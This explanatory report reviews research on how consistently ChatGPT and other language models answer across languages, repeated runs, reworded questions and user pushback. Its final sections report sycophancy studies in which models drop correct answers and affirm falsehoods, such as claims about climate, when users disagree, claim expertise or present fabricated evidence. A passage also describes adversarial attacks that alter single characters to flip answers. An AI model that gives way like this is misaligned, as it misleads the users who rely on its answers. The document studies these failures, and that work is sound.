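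English had a clearer lead in a task closer to fact-checking. *Multilingual and Cross-Lingual Citation Needed Detection on Wikipedia for Lower-Resource Languages* (2026) tested how well GPT-5 could decide which Wikipedia statements need a citation. GPT-5 scored 79.6 in English, an average of 71.1 in seven other high-resource languages, such as German and Russian, and an average of 67.3 in five languages with less text, including Armenian and Albanian. English's lead over the other high-resource languages was larger than their lead over the languages with less text.

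The evidence is more limited for languages with very little text online. GPT-5.5 averaged 77.5% across the 91 languages in the exam test, which is too high for it to have scored only 25%, the result expected from random guessing, in all 32 African languages included. But it could still have done very badly in a few languages. Differences between languages may also not show up on easy questions. In *XLGoBench*, models scored close to 100% in every language on simple puzzles, and gaps appeared only at intermediate difficulty, with the largest in Tamil and Telugu.

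Longer tasks can also widen the gap between languages. *OmnilingualGAIA2* (2026) tested software agents on tasks in 11 languages. Its results by model size cover only the open Qwen 3.5 models, so they do not apply directly to ChatGPT. The smallest model completed 17.8% of the English tasks and 3.0% of the Hindi ones, while the largest completed 31.6% and 9.2%. The gap was therefore wider for the largest model, at 22 percentage points rather than 15, but its Hindi score was more than a quarter of its English score, compared with about a sixth for the smallest.

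None of these studies tested GPT-6 or GPT-6.2.

### Agreement between languages

ChatGPT should give the same answer to the same question in any language. Two correct answers always agree, so higher agreement between languages may only reflect higher accuracy. To measure whether a new method improves agreement apart from any gain in accuracy, *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge* (2026) compares pairs of answers separately according to whether both, one or neither is correct.

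A model can also look consistent by being wrong in every language, so *Fair Fact-Checking* (2026) takes only the claims a model judges correctly in English and measures what share it also judges correctly in another language. The invented figures below show the difference.

| Per 100 questions | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right in both languages | 70 | 10 |
| Right only in English | 12 | 10 |
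| Right only in Hindi | 3 | 0 |
| Wrong in both | 15 | 80 |
| Both right or both wrong | 85% | 90% |
| Right in Hindi, out of those right in English | 85% | 50% |

Model B seems more consistent in the fifth row, but half of its correct English answers go wrong in Hindi.

A model can also give consistent results across languages because it favors one answer. In *SWORD* (2026), models judged true statements and distorted versions of them. The open Qwen3 models gave similar results across languages on the distorted statements, mainly because they tended to answer "false" to everything. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash was stable across languages on both true and distorted statements. The open models Llama 3.1 and Mistral Nemo behaved differently in Western and Asian languages on the distorted statements.

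The highest agreement across languages for a ChatGPT model comes from a test of political opinions. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) asked models how they would vote on Swiss ballot questions in German, French, Italian and Romansh. GPT-5.4 gave the same answer in all four languages on 97.9% of the votes, compared with 93.8% for Claude and 50.0% for Mistral. GPT-5.4 said yes about half the time, so if its answers in the four languages were unrelated, they would all have matched on only about 13% of the votes. Its agreement is therefore far above chance, even with Romansh included, which has very little text online. But these questions have no correct answer, so the result does not show that GPT-5.4 gives the same facts in every language.

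On the Indian exam, GPT-5 was right in only one of the two languages on 10.6% of the questions. Some of those differences would also have appeared by chance between two attempts in English, so a tester has to repeat the questions within each language to separate the effect of language from chance. *Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs* (2026) collected 20 answers per fact in each language and compared how often each answer occurred. Answers were unstable across languages in all four models tested, but those were open models, including OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which ChatGPT does not use.

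### Local and everyday knowledge

GPT-5.5 scored 13.6 points lower on facts found mainly in local sources than on well-documented facts about a place. Romanou and colleagues also found that models missed some local facts in both the original language and English, and that these facts were concentrated in certain countries. Asking in another language does not help with them, because the model probably never learned them. However, the two kinds of fact are hard to separate. GPT-5.5 sorted them, and people who sorted a sample by hand chose the same category 76% of the time.

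In *When Trivia Is Not Trivial*, Mosolova and Seddah (2026) tested 30 models, all of them open, with 3,300 quiz questions on popular culture and other everyday subjects in six European languages. The average score was 51% in English and French, and between 45% and 47% in Italian, German, Spanish and Dutch. Guessing would be expected to score 25%. The subject of a question affected scores more than its language did. All 30 models correctly gave the diameter of a golden sphere in the Indian town of Auroville, but only four correctly identified what is on the pin worn by Katniss, the heroine of *The Hunger Games*.

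Multiple-choice tests may overstate local knowledge. For *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (2026), Uzor, Lemofouet and colleagues wrote 296 questions with speakers of Igbo, a language of about 30 million people in Nigeria. They tested six open models and two older commercial ones, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash. On multiple-choice questions, GPT-4o mini scored 7.1 points lower in Igbo than in English, while Llama 3.3 70B fell from 99.0% in English to 46.1% in Igbo.

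The researchers then removed the options and asked for short explanations for 59 of the questions, and an Igbo speaker graded the responses. Most models showed serious gaps in their knowledge even in English, so the options had probably helped them get many answers right. Switching to Igbo mainly made the writing worse and, for most models, did not significantly reduce accuracy. Language models used as graders agreed with the human on the quality of the writing but not on whether the content was true, so an automatic grader could pass a fluent answer that an Igbo speaker would reject.

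## Asking the same question again

A score from a single run shows how many questions a model got right, but not whether it would get the same ones right next time. GPT-5 answered about a tenth of the Indian exam questions correctly in one language but not the other, and chance could have caused some of those mismatches. To measure the effect of chance, testers ask the same question several times, each in a new conversation.

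### Measuring consistency

Suppose a model answers a question correctly with probability p, and each attempt is independent of the others. If a tester asks the question k times, three measures describe the likely outcome:

- All-k accuracy, often written pass^k, is the probability that every attempt is right: p<sup>k</sup>.
- Any-k accuracy, often written pass@k, is the probability that at least one attempt is right: 1 − (1 − p)<sup>k</sup>.
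- Test-retest agreement is the probability that two attempts are both right or both wrong: p<sup>2</sup> + (1 − p)<sup>2</sup>.

For a whole test, the tester calculates each measure for every question and averages the results. These averages depend on how p varies between questions, as these three invented models show. All three have an accuracy of 80%.

| Measure | p = 0.8 on every question | 80% of questions always right, 20% always wrong | 70% always right, 20% right half the time, 10% always wrong |
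|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Right in all ten runs | 10.7% | 80% | 70% |
| Right in at least one of ten runs | Over 99.9% | 80% | 90% |
| Test-retest agreement | 68% | 100% | 90% |

Taking the majority of five answers would raise the first model's accuracy to about 94% but leave the second's at 80%.

Any-k accuracy is useful when someone can recognise the right answer among several, as a programmer can by running the code. A person who asks a factual question usually can't tell which answer is right, so all-k accuracy is more relevant.

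Real models fall between the first two columns. If a model's accuracy is a, its all-k accuracy lies between a<sup>k</sup> and a. Its agreement equals a<sup>2</sup> + (1 − a)<sup>2</sup> plus twice the variance of p across the questions. In the third column the variance is 0.11, which raises agreement from 68% to 90%.

As with agreement between languages, a model can score highly by being wrong nearly every time. A model with a 5% chance of answering each question correctly has an agreement of 90.5%. The measure also counts two different wrong answers, such as 1987 and 1991 for the fall of the Berlin Wall, as agreement, so a tester who cares about that difference has to compare the answers themselves. In the Stanford comparison, the chat interfaces' agreement of 94.8% means that one answer was right and the other wrong in about one in twenty pairs of runs.

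Testers can't observe p directly, so they estimate these measures from a limited number of runs. Suppose a model gets a question right in five of six runs. There are 15 ways to choose four of the six runs, and five of them contain only right answers, so the estimated all-4 accuracy is 5/15, or 33%. Raising 5/6 to the fourth power instead gives 48%, but on average this method makes models look more consistent than they are.

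Asking a question only a few times can also miss occasional errors. A model that answers a question correctly 90% of the time has a 73% chance of making no mistakes in three runs, but a 35% chance of making none in ten.

### Why the answers vary

Answers vary because each token is drawn at random. Even at temperature 0, rounding differences that depend on how busy the server is can change the answer. Thinking Machines, which traced this rounding effect in 2025, asked Qwen3-235B, an open Chinese model, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers.

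All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave the physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". Both are true, so the rounding only changed which of two acceptable phrases appeared. When the engineers rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected the result, all 1,000 answers were identical. This kind of variation should matter more for reasoning models, since a longer chain of thought contains more places where two tokens are nearly tied.

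Answers from the public version of ChatGPT can vary for other reasons too. A web search may return different pages from one minute to the next. OpenAI may also send the same question to different models or settings, or test a change on some users. Repeating a question measures the combined effect of these causes but does not separate them.

### Early tests on medical questions

Some of the first repeated tests used exam questions. In *ChatGPT's Response Consistency*, Funk (2024) reports entering 450 medical exam questions into ChatGPT by hand, three times with each of two models.

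| | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 57.7% | 85.7% |
| Right in all three rounds | 44.9% | 77.8% |
| Expected in all three rounds if every question were equally hard | 19.2% | 62.9% |

The last row is the accuracy cubed. Both models did far better than that, so their errors were concentrated on particular questions. GPT-4 was also more consistent than its accuracy alone would suggest: its all-three score was 91% of its accuracy, compared with 78% for GPT-3.5. Both models are now obsolete, but the same comparison works for any model.

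Later testers often used more rounds. A study of 719 business hypotheses, for example, asked ChatGPT about each one ten times.

### Humanity's First Exam

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), released by Google DeepMind on 24 November 2026, is the most demanding test of repeated answers so far. It tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy. In one, the model sees a photograph and has to count the coffee mugs at the front that have no steam rising from them. In another, it has to list the color of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

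The researchers began with social media posts about simple mistakes by leading models. They used these and other sources to list basic skills, such as counting objects, doing simple sums and following formatting rules, then wrote new questions that each tested one skill. A question qualified only if it was easy to explain, needed no special knowledge, and would make a model's failure look absurd. It also had to produce at least one error when the researchers asked it four times on each of five models from early 2026.

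Each original question chosen for the final test has three variants that change the wording, objects or layout but keep the underlying logic, according to Faisal (2026) in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*. The 544 questions form 136 families of four and cover 20 skills. Google DeepMind has published 112 of the questions and keeps the other 432 private so that developers can't train on them.

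A model passes a family on the main score, family pass^4, only if it answers all four questions correctly in all four attempts, for 16 correct answers in total. If its chances on the four questions are p<sub>1</sub>, p<sub>2</sub>, p<sub>3</sub> and p<sub>4</sub>, and all attempts are independent, its chance of passing is (p<sub>1</sub> × p<sub>2</sub> × p<sub>3</sub> × p<sub>4</sub>)<sup>4</sup>. The score is the average over all families.

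The researchers collected six answers to each question. They seem to have averaged the scores over every possible choice of four, because the highest published score, 92.4%, does not correspond to a whole number of families (125 would be 91.9% and 126 would be 92.6%). If so, one wrong answer among the six to a question cuts the family's credit by two thirds.

The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Each also scored 100% on family pass@4, a lenient score that counts a family as solved if the model solves it at least once. On the main score, family pass^4, they scored between 80.5% and 92.4%, averaging 85.8%.

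GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest single-try accuracy (97.8%) and the highest family score (92.4%). GPT-6.2 Sol was second in single-try accuracy with 97.3%, and Google's Gemini 4 Neon was third with 96.8%. Gemini 4 Carbon had a family score of 80.5%, Claude Fable 5.2 had 73.7%, and the weakest of the 18 models had 18.6%.

Astra gave a wrong answer 2.2% of the time, and in nearly 8% of families it failed to give 16 correct answers in a row. Faisal's summary that the best model "fails nearly 8% of the time" mixes up these two scores.

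Astra's family score is also better than its single-try accuracy suggests. If it had a 97.8% chance of answering each question correctly, it would get all 16 answers right in only 70% of families, so its errors must be concentrated in a few families. This is better for users than scattered errors, provided they can tell which tasks are risky.

One guide is whether the question involves an image. Problems with visual perception caused 73% of the wrong answers across the models. The main kinds, according to Rojas (2026) in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, were errors about position, direction or path (31% of all wrong answers) and miscounted objects (23%). Of the 544 questions, 316 include images and 228 are text only. Even if the other 27% of errors all occurred on text-only questions, the models would have failed those about half as often as questions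 with images. The overall scores therefore probably understate how well the models answer typed factual questions. Giving the models more time to reason helped much less with images than with text.

Small error rates matter most when software uses the answers without a person checking them. Rojas points out that a model with a single-try accuracy of 96% to 98% can still fail most jobs with many steps. If each step has a 97% chance of being right, a job that needs every step to be right fails more than half the time once it has 23 steps.

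The scores don't show how reliable these models are on easy questions in general, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one model had already failed. An ordinary set of easy questions would produce higher scores. They made this selection using two models from Google, two from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, GPT-5.5. If new models share their predecessors' weaknesses, the selection would have put Google's and Anthropic's models at a disadvantage more often than OpenAI's, which could explain part of the GPT-6.2 models' lead. With 136 families, a score near 92% also has a margin of error of roughly four or five points either way.

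People also got some of the questions wrong. Faisal reports that at least three of four human raters answered each seed question correctly, and that the raters' average accuracy was 90.8%. If both figures describe the same questions, more than a third of the questions had one rater who answered incorrectly, though not always the same rater. Astra's 97.8% on a single try is higher than the human average, but the raters' figure covers only the seed questions, so the two are not strictly comparable. Nobody has reported how often a person would get 16 out of 16.

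Finally, the models had no system prompt, web search or ability to run code. The test therefore measured the models rather than ChatGPT, whose tools and hidden instructions could make its answers more or less consistent.

### Security advice

The questions in Humanity's First Exam have short answers that are either right or wrong. Two answers to a request for advice can differ in wording and detail and both be good, so testers need a way to tell a harmless difference from a contradiction.

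In *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild*, Kim, Wu and colleagues (2026) took 270 requests for digital security and privacy advice from a large collection of real chatbot conversations. They put each request to five models ten times. GPT-5.5 ran through the API at its default settings, with reasoning and web search.

To measure quality, the researchers gave each question a checklist of what a correct answer should include. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 and Claude Opus 4.7 then scored the answers from 1 to 10. The researchers averaged the three models' scores because GPT-5.5, which they had at first used as the only grader, gave its own answers the highest average score, and Gemini 3.1 did the same with its own.

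The consistency test used only the sentences that the graders had quoted as evidence for the checklist items. Another model judged whether the quotes from one answer implied those from another, in both directions. Ten answers make 45 pairs, and a question counted as consistent if their average score was above 0.5.

| Model | Average quality (out of 10) | Questions with good answers on average (7 or more) | Questions answered consistently |
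|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 8.67 | 98% | 97.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 | 8.52 | 94% | 94.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 8.47 | 91% | 92.2% |
| Qwen 3 | 7.90 | 77% | 89.6% |
| Llama 4 | 6.71 | 47% | 97.4% |

Llama 4 was the most consistent model but gave the worst advice, and even good answers can conflict. When asked whether HTTPS, the secure connection shown by a browser's padlock, makes a website safe, Claude said in one run that it guarantees both encryption and the identity of the domain, and in another that it guarantees only encryption. Both answers scored at least 9 for quality. Two Gemini answers gave the same default file permissions for Linux, but only one recommended stricter settings for private data.

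The threshold for counting a question as consistent is lenient, so GPT-5.5 could have scored 97.0% even if its answers often conflicted. Suppose each pair of answers scores 1 if they agree and 0 if they contradict each other. If seven answers to a question say one thing and three say the opposite, 24 of the 45 pairs agree. The average is 0.53, so the question still counts as consistent, but a user who asked it twice would get contradictory answers almost half the time.

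### Recommendation lists

Answers vary much more when people ask for a list. For *Ask Again*, Busch-Geertsema, Selby and Vollmer (2026) collected 60,000 responses from the public websites of ChatGPT, Gemini and the search chatbot Perplexity between 11 and 14 July 2026. Without logging in, they asked each chatbot 200 questions that call for a list, such as requests for board game recommendations, asking each question 50 times from Germany and 50 times from the United States.

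Across all three chatbots, two answers to the same question named a different first item 32% of the time. ChatGPT's rate was somewhat lower, at 28%. On average, two ChatGPT lists for the same question shared 63% of their combined items. Over 50 repetitions, ChatGPT's first item changed at least once for two thirds of the question-and-country combinations.

This matters most to someone who takes the first suggestion, or to a company that wants to know whether ChatGPT recommends its product. Busch-Geertsema and colleagues tested how many runs it takes to find the item that a chatbot most often puts first. Eight runs were almost always enough when that item led the runner-up by at least 40 percentage points. When the lead was 10 points or less, eight runs were enough only about half the time, and 25 runs about 60% of the time. When the lead is that small, reporting how often each item comes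 first makes more sense than naming a winner.

Stability depended mainly on the individual question. The topic, the chatbot and the country together explained less than 5% of the variation between combinations. Lists were more stable for objective questions than for subjective ones, and more stable for questions the researchers wrote than for questions from existing collections, including one of real conversations. A test that uses only researchers' own questions may therefore overstate how consistent a chatbot is for its users.

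Web search explains only part of the variation. The study scored the similarity of two lists from 0 to 1, giving more weight to the top items. ChatGPT averaged 0.73 overall and 0.82 when the answers came from the same search query and cited the same websites, but the lists still differed. Answers collected close together in time were no more alike than those collected further apart, which rules out a gradual change during the collection. The data can't show how much of the remaining variation came from random sampling, routing between models or experiments by the companies.

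None of these figures measures accuracy. Two different lists of good board games can both be reasonable, but if a question has exactly three correct answers, a list whose items change every time must sometimes be wrong or incomplete.

### Screening the same records twice

Two runs can have the same score and still disagree about individual cases. In *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (Figalová, Huestegge and Böckler-Raettig, 2026), people and language models sorted 1,131 research papers by title and abstract to find those that might belong in a review of how people interpret each other's gaze. Wrongly excluding a paper is a more serious error than wrongly including one, because nobody will then read the excluded paper in full.

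The researchers ran GPT-5.4 twice with the same instructions and the same division of the papers into files. The two runs had nearly the same totals. Each kept between 42% and 45% of the papers and found about 82% or 83% of the 316 that later proved eligible. The human screeners' results fell in the same ranges.

The two GPT-5.4 runs disagreed on 94 papers and agreed on the other 91.7%. Two runs that each kept about 44% of the papers at random would have agreed on roughly half, so GPT-5.4 was far more consistent than chance. But 29 of the 94 disputed papers were eligible, or 9% of all eligible papers. Whether each of these reached the review would have depended on which run the researchers used.

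Such disagreements can help researchers catch wrongly excluded papers. If the researchers had kept every paper that either run kept, they would have found about 87% of the eligible papers, but they would have had to read more papers in full. GPT-5.4 excluded the other 13% both times, so comparing the two runs would not have exposed those errors. The true share found may be lower, because the researchers only confirmed eligibility for papers they had selected for full reading and could obtain.

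### Answers on different days

Most of these studies repeated their questions within a short period. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact reports a longer test in *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*. It asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks, and its staff graded the repeated answers to 22 questions, which ranged from simple facts to disputed subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers.

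Full Fact found many of the answers accurate, and no chatbot repeated the main piece of misinformation associated with the more sensitive questions. In a handful of cases the answers were clearly inconsistent, and one model stopped giving a coherent answer. Outdated information was a recurring problem, with some chatbots presenting an old policy or figure as current. Several also gave rules that apply in one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere. These findings cover several chatbots together, so they do not show how often ChatGPT was at fault.

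A chatbot can answer a question wrong on Sunday and right on Monday without having improved overnight. If a model has an 80% chance of answering correctly each day, one of two consecutive daily answers will be right and the other wrong 32% of the time. Over 70 days, it would switch between right and wrong about 22 times.

To detect a real change, a tester has to ask the question several times on each day. If eight of ten answers are right on Sunday and seven of ten on Monday, chance could explain the difference. If the score rises from two to nine, something has probably changed, such as the model, its settings or the web pages it finds.

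The correct answer may also change during a long test. If the government raises a benefit in the fifth week of a ten-week test, a chatbot that gives the same figure throughout is consistent but wrong for about half the weeks. The answer key therefore also needs to record when each answer was correct.

### Changed wording and changed content

Full Fact counts a chatbot as consistent if it gives materially the same answer over time and when asked in different ways. Its answers can vary for different reasons when a question is repeated and when it is reworded. Changing the question's content is a separate case, because it may call for a different answer.

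| What changes | Example | Should the answer change? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | "What is the capital of Australia?", asked twice | No |
| The wording | "Which city is Australia's capital?" | No |
| The content | "What is the capital of Austria?" | Yes |
| The date | "Who is Australia's prime minister?", asked before and after an election | Only if the fact has changed |

The families in Humanity's First Exam combine repetition with changes in wording and content, so a low family score can have more than one cause. Suppose a model attempts each of the four questions in a family four times. In one family, it always gets three questions right and always fails the fourth. In another, it gets each question right in three of four attempts. It has 12 correct answers out of 16 in both families and passes neither. Asking again and taking the most common answer would not help in the first family,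 because the model always fails one version of the task, but it probably would in the second, where the answers vary by chance. Kelly and colleagues also use pass^4 for single questions, which leaves out the differences between versions.

It can be hard to separate changes in wording from changes in content, even in a study designed to test rewording. In *Semantic repeatability and reproducibility of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash*, Dalla Pria, Nelson and Ivanek (2026) asked 15 questions about H5N1 bird flu 30 times each. They also wrote five versions of each question and asked every version 30 times. They use "repeatability" for the similarity between answers to the identical question and "reproducibility" for the similarity between answers across the five versions.

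One question was whether a mother can pass the virus to a baby through breastfeeding. In one version the model had to compare possible transmission routes, and in another it had to start with a prior belief and update it with evidence. These instructions call for different explanations, so the answers could reasonably differ even if their conclusions were the same.

Both models' answers had an average similarity between 0.93 and 0.97. The researchers converted each answer into a vector and rescaled the similarity so that two unrelated vectors would score 0.5 instead of 0. On the original scale, the range is 0.86 to 0.94. Answers about the same virus share most of their vocabulary, so "yes" and "no" answers to the breastfeeding question could still score as similar. Kim and colleagues tried similar methods on 50 pairs of security answers and found that checking whether one answer implied the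 other matched their own judgment better than those methods did.

GPT-5's reproducibility (how alike its answers were across different versions of a question) was significantly higher than its repeatability (how alike they were when the same version was repeated), probably because the two were calculated differently. For repeatability, Dalla Pria and colleagues compared individual answers. For reproducibility, they averaged the 30 answers to each version and compared the averages, which removes most of the random variation between runs. A fair test of rewording would compare individual answers in both cases.

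## Rewording the question and disagreeing with the answer

People rephrase questions, misspell words, and object when an answer looks wrong to them. A reliable chatbot would keep a correct answer in all these cases, but change its answer when the user is right to object.

### Spelling errors and paraphrases

Besides scoring ChatGPT on about 190,000 questions, Tan and colleagues asked each GPT model 1,433 questions in three versions: the original, one with random spelling errors, and a paraphrase. They called a model stable on a question if it got all three versions right or all three wrong. The table shows how often each pattern of right and wrong answers occurred, assuming the published counts list the versions in the order above.

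| Original | Misspelled | Paraphrased | ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 588 | 798 |
| Right | Right | Wrong | 49 | 0 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 72 | 0 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 68 | 65 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 52 | 54 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 27 | 0 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | 32 | 0 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 545 | 516 |

ChatGPT's stability was 79.06%. It got 41.0% of the questions right in every version and 38.0% wrong in every version, so nearly half of its stability came from questions it always got wrong. An older OpenAI model, text-davinci-002, had a higher stability of 80.30%, but only because it got more questions wrong in every version. It got 495 questions right in all three versions and 656 wrong in all three.

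A more useful measure considers only the questions that a model answered correctly in their original form. ChatGPT answered 777 correctly in that form, and it also answered 588 of those (76%) correctly in both other versions.

Some answers would have changed by chance even without new wording, but Tan and colleagues did not measure how many by asking each question three times with the same wording. Such a test would also have produced a stability of 79% if ChatGPT had always given the same answer to 72% of the questions and had even odds of being right on the rest.

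The direction of the changes partly makes up for the missing comparison. If the changes were random, right answers should become wrong about as often as wrong ones become right. With spelling errors, 140 answers went from right to wrong and only 79 from wrong to right, a gap that would almost never arise by chance. With paraphrases the numbers were 117 and 84, which is weaker evidence. Although many individual answers changed, ChatGPT's accuracy fell only from 54.2% on the original questions to 51.9% on the paraphrases and 50.0% on the misspelled versions.

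GPT-4's stability of 91.70% needs more caution. In its column, the misspelled and paraphrased versions of a question never have different results. That is very unlikely across 1,433 questions, since ChatGPT's results for those two versions differed on 180. The same set of GPT-4 replies may have been counted twice. If so, its figure compares only two versions of each question, and two versions agree more easily than three. ChatGPT's original answers matched its answers to the misspelled questions 84.7% of the time and to the paraphrases 86.0% of the time, so GPT-4's lead would shrink from nearly 13 points to six or seven. The published counts contain at least one other slip, since those for text-davinci-003 add up to 1,443 instead of 1,433.

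For *Can Large Language Models Provide Security & Privacy Advice?* (2023), Chen, Arunasalam and Celik asked GPT-3.5 and Google's chatbot Bard about 122 popular misconceptions in March 2023, such as the belief that any website using HTTPS is trustworthy. Each prompt said that the user had heard a claim and asked whether it was true. The researchers asked about every misconception five times in the same words and once in each of four paraphrases. They counted a reply as an error if it supported the misconception.

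GPT-3.5's error rate was 10.6 percentage points higher when researchers repeated a question word for word than when they asked it once, and another 6.6 points higher when they paraphrased it. Repeating a question cannot make a model less accurate on average, so the researchers presumably counted an error if any of the replies supported the misconception. If so, chance variation between replies caused more of the increase than the new wording did.

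A paraphrase can also change the meaning by accident. One of the 122 misconceptions is that consent to the use of personal data must be "explicit" under the European Union's privacy law. The law requires explicit consent only in certain cases, such as for health data, and unambiguous consent otherwise. If a paraphrasing tool replaced "explicit" with "clear", the false claim would become roughly true, and a model would be right to accept it. Chen, Arunasalam and Celik checked sample paraphrases by hand when choosing their tools, which reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

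Shen and colleagues looked for the worst case instead. They used adversarial attacks, in which software searches for small changes to a question that will make the model's answer wrong. GPT-3.5 was highly vulnerable to changes in characters and in whole sentences, and sometimes changing one character altered the answer. The researchers also found a prompt that made the model state its confidence. The software could then favor changes that lowered the stated confidence, which raised the attacks' average success rate by 38 percentage points.

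These attacks show that some correct answers are fragile, but not how often an ordinary typing error will make one wrong. The software can try many changes and keep the most damaging, while a user's mistakes are mostly random. The four-point loss that Tan and colleagues measured with random errors is a better guide to everyday use, at least for the 2023 model.

### Questions whose answers should change

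A model that responded only to a question's topic would do well on paraphrases, so testers also make small changes that reverse the correct answer, or ask several questions whose answers must be consistent with each other.

| Relation | Questions | Answers that fit together |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | "Is it true that whales are mammals?" and "Is it true that whales are not mammals?" | One yes and one no |
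| Reversed order, same meaning | "Does Spain border Portugal?" and "Does Portugal border Spain?" | Two of the same |
| Reversed order, opposite meaning | "Is the Nile longer than the Danube?" and "Is the Danube longer than the Nile?" | One yes and one no |
| Transitivity | "Is the Nile longer than the Danube?", "Is the Danube longer than the Thames?" and "Is the Nile longer than the Thames?" | If the first two are yes, so is the third |

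Testers can check a model's consistency without an answer key. If a model says yes both to a statement and to its negation, one of the two replies must be wrong. A model that contradicts itself on 30% of such pairs therefore gets at least 15% of the questions wrong. Consistency does not show that the answers are right, however, since a model that answered every question wrong would never contradict itself.

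Negating the question also reveals when a model is giving a default answer, as GPT-4 seemed to do for hard numbers in the 2023 test of primes. Rewording the question might never have revealed this, because a model that always says yes gives the same answer to every paraphrase. It contradicts itself only when it also says yes to the negated question.

In a related test, Tan and colleagues replaced the phrase that determined what kind of reasoning a question required. An invented example is changing "more than" to "fewer than". The models had to write a database query for the new question, and the researchers checked by hand whether it contained the expected keywords. GPT-3.5 succeeded in 73.75% of cases and GPT-4 in 71.25%.

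The difference between the models means little. The scores for each kind of reasoning are all multiples of 5%, which suggests 20 questions of each of the four kinds, or 80 in total. If so, GPT-4 failed on only two more questions than GPT-3.5. A model may also understand the new question but write bad database code, so a correct query is not the same as a correct answer.

In another test, Tan and colleagues told the models what type of answer to give, such as a number or a date. This hint should not change a correct answer. GPT-3.5 did 7.15 points better on questions about numbers but 8.58 points worse on questions about dates. These changes are only five and six questions out of 70, and without repeated runs, they could easily be due to chance.

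### Objecting to a correct answer

In all of these tests, the model receives only the question. In a conversation, it also receives the user's reaction to its answer, and it may abandon a correct answer to agree with the user. Researchers call this tendency sycophancy.

In an early study, *The Earth is Flat because*, Xu, Lin and colleagues chose factual questions that language models could answer correctly and then argued for a false answer over several turns. If a model had not started from a correct answer, a wrong final answer might only show that it lacked the fact.

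In a later test of this kind, *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs*, by Tan, Chin and colleagues, found that GPT-4o's accuracy was only 27.32% when a user kept arguing for wrong answers. The questions came from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the academic test MMLU. This is the accuracy after the pressure, so the other 73% includes questions that GPT-4o would have got wrong anyway.

The University of Arizona's *Generative AI succumbs to conversational misinformed pressure and argument*, published in September 2026, describes long conversations with seven models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. The researchers repeated false statements in some conversations and argued more and more forcefully in others. GPT-3.5 was the most likely to affirm the repeated falsehoods, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet the least. Some models alternated between accepting and rejecting the same false statement within one conversation,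 so the result of a test that looked only at the last reply would depend on when the conversation stopped.

DeepSeek-R1 ranked as the easiest to persuade through argument, but mostly because it often replied with sarcasm that the researchers could not interpret reliably. Its ranking may reflect how they marked the replies as much as how the model behaved. The study took three years, and its senior author, Marvin Slepian, said that the same faults remained. The newest of the seven models dates from January 2025, so the study provides no direct evidence about GPT-5 or its successors.

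*AI Gets Climate Science Right* (2026), a UN news story carried by allAfrica, describes a report by UNESCO and University College London, presented in November 2026. The researchers challenged 15 models' correct answers to climate questions, first by disagreeing, then by claiming to be experts, and finally by presenting fabricated evidence. Every model abandoned correct answers at least sometimes, and some accepted the false claim that carbon dioxide is not the main driver of climate change.

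About eight in ten of the answers that changed did so at the first sign of disagreement, but this figure doesn't measure how many of all the challenged answers changed. If 20 out of 100 challenged correct answers changed, about 16 would have done so at the first objection. If 90 changed, about 72 would have. Both cases fit the figure, but the model in the second case is far less reliable. *AI models are easy to pressure into giving false climate information* (Heath, 2026) quotes the report as finding "limitations as a trustworthy broker of climate information". How serious those limitations are depends on the share of all challenged answers that changed, and on how much that share differed between the 15 models.

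### What happens after a model gives way

In *Knowledge After Collapse*, Dutta, Patil and Bajaj (2026) define each step precisely enough to measure how often a model abandons a correct answer for a wrong one under pressure. They challenged a model only on questions it had answered correctly in two different wordings. Over up to four turns, the user pressed a particular wrong answer by contradicting the model, stating the wrong answer confidently, insisting on it, and finally appealing to an authority. A model failed only if it explicitly adopted that wrong answer, not if it declined to answer or made a different mistake.

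The main tests used eight small open models, not ChatGPT. After a model gave in to disagreement, the researchers asked the question again in the same conversation and, separately, in a new one. The table shows percentages, and its last two columns cover only the cases in which the model had given in.

| Model | Adopted the wrong answer | Right when asked again in the same conversation | Right in a new conversation |
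|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 89.7 | 54.0 | 95.4 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 55.4 | 89.9 | 95.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 95.8 | 8.0 | 89.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 7B | 92.5 | 100.0 | 87.1 |

The last two models gave way almost equally often, but the DeepSeek model returned to the right answer every time the researchers asked again, while the Llama model nearly always stayed wrong until they started a new conversation. The researchers also worded the repeated question differently in the new conversation, so the earlier messages may not explain the whole difference. In a stricter comparison with the same final question, the Llama model was right in 16 of 46 cases when given the full conversation and in 42 of 46 when the earlier messages contained only the question and a neutral acknowledgment.

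A new conversation did not help every model. Dutta and colleagues also tested six larger open models through commercial services, including two from OpenAI's gpt-oss family. Together these models adopted a wrong answer 87 times. They then gave the right answer 79 times in the same conversation and 75 times in a new one.

The form of the pressure mattered too. Qwen 3.5 4B adopted the wrong answer in 82.6% of cases in the main test, but only three times in a separate test with ordinary disagreement. Spreading the pressure over several turns, instead of presenting it all at the end, raised its rate by 27.3 points. The percentage of answers changed therefore depends on both the model and the script testers use.

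### When changing an answer is right

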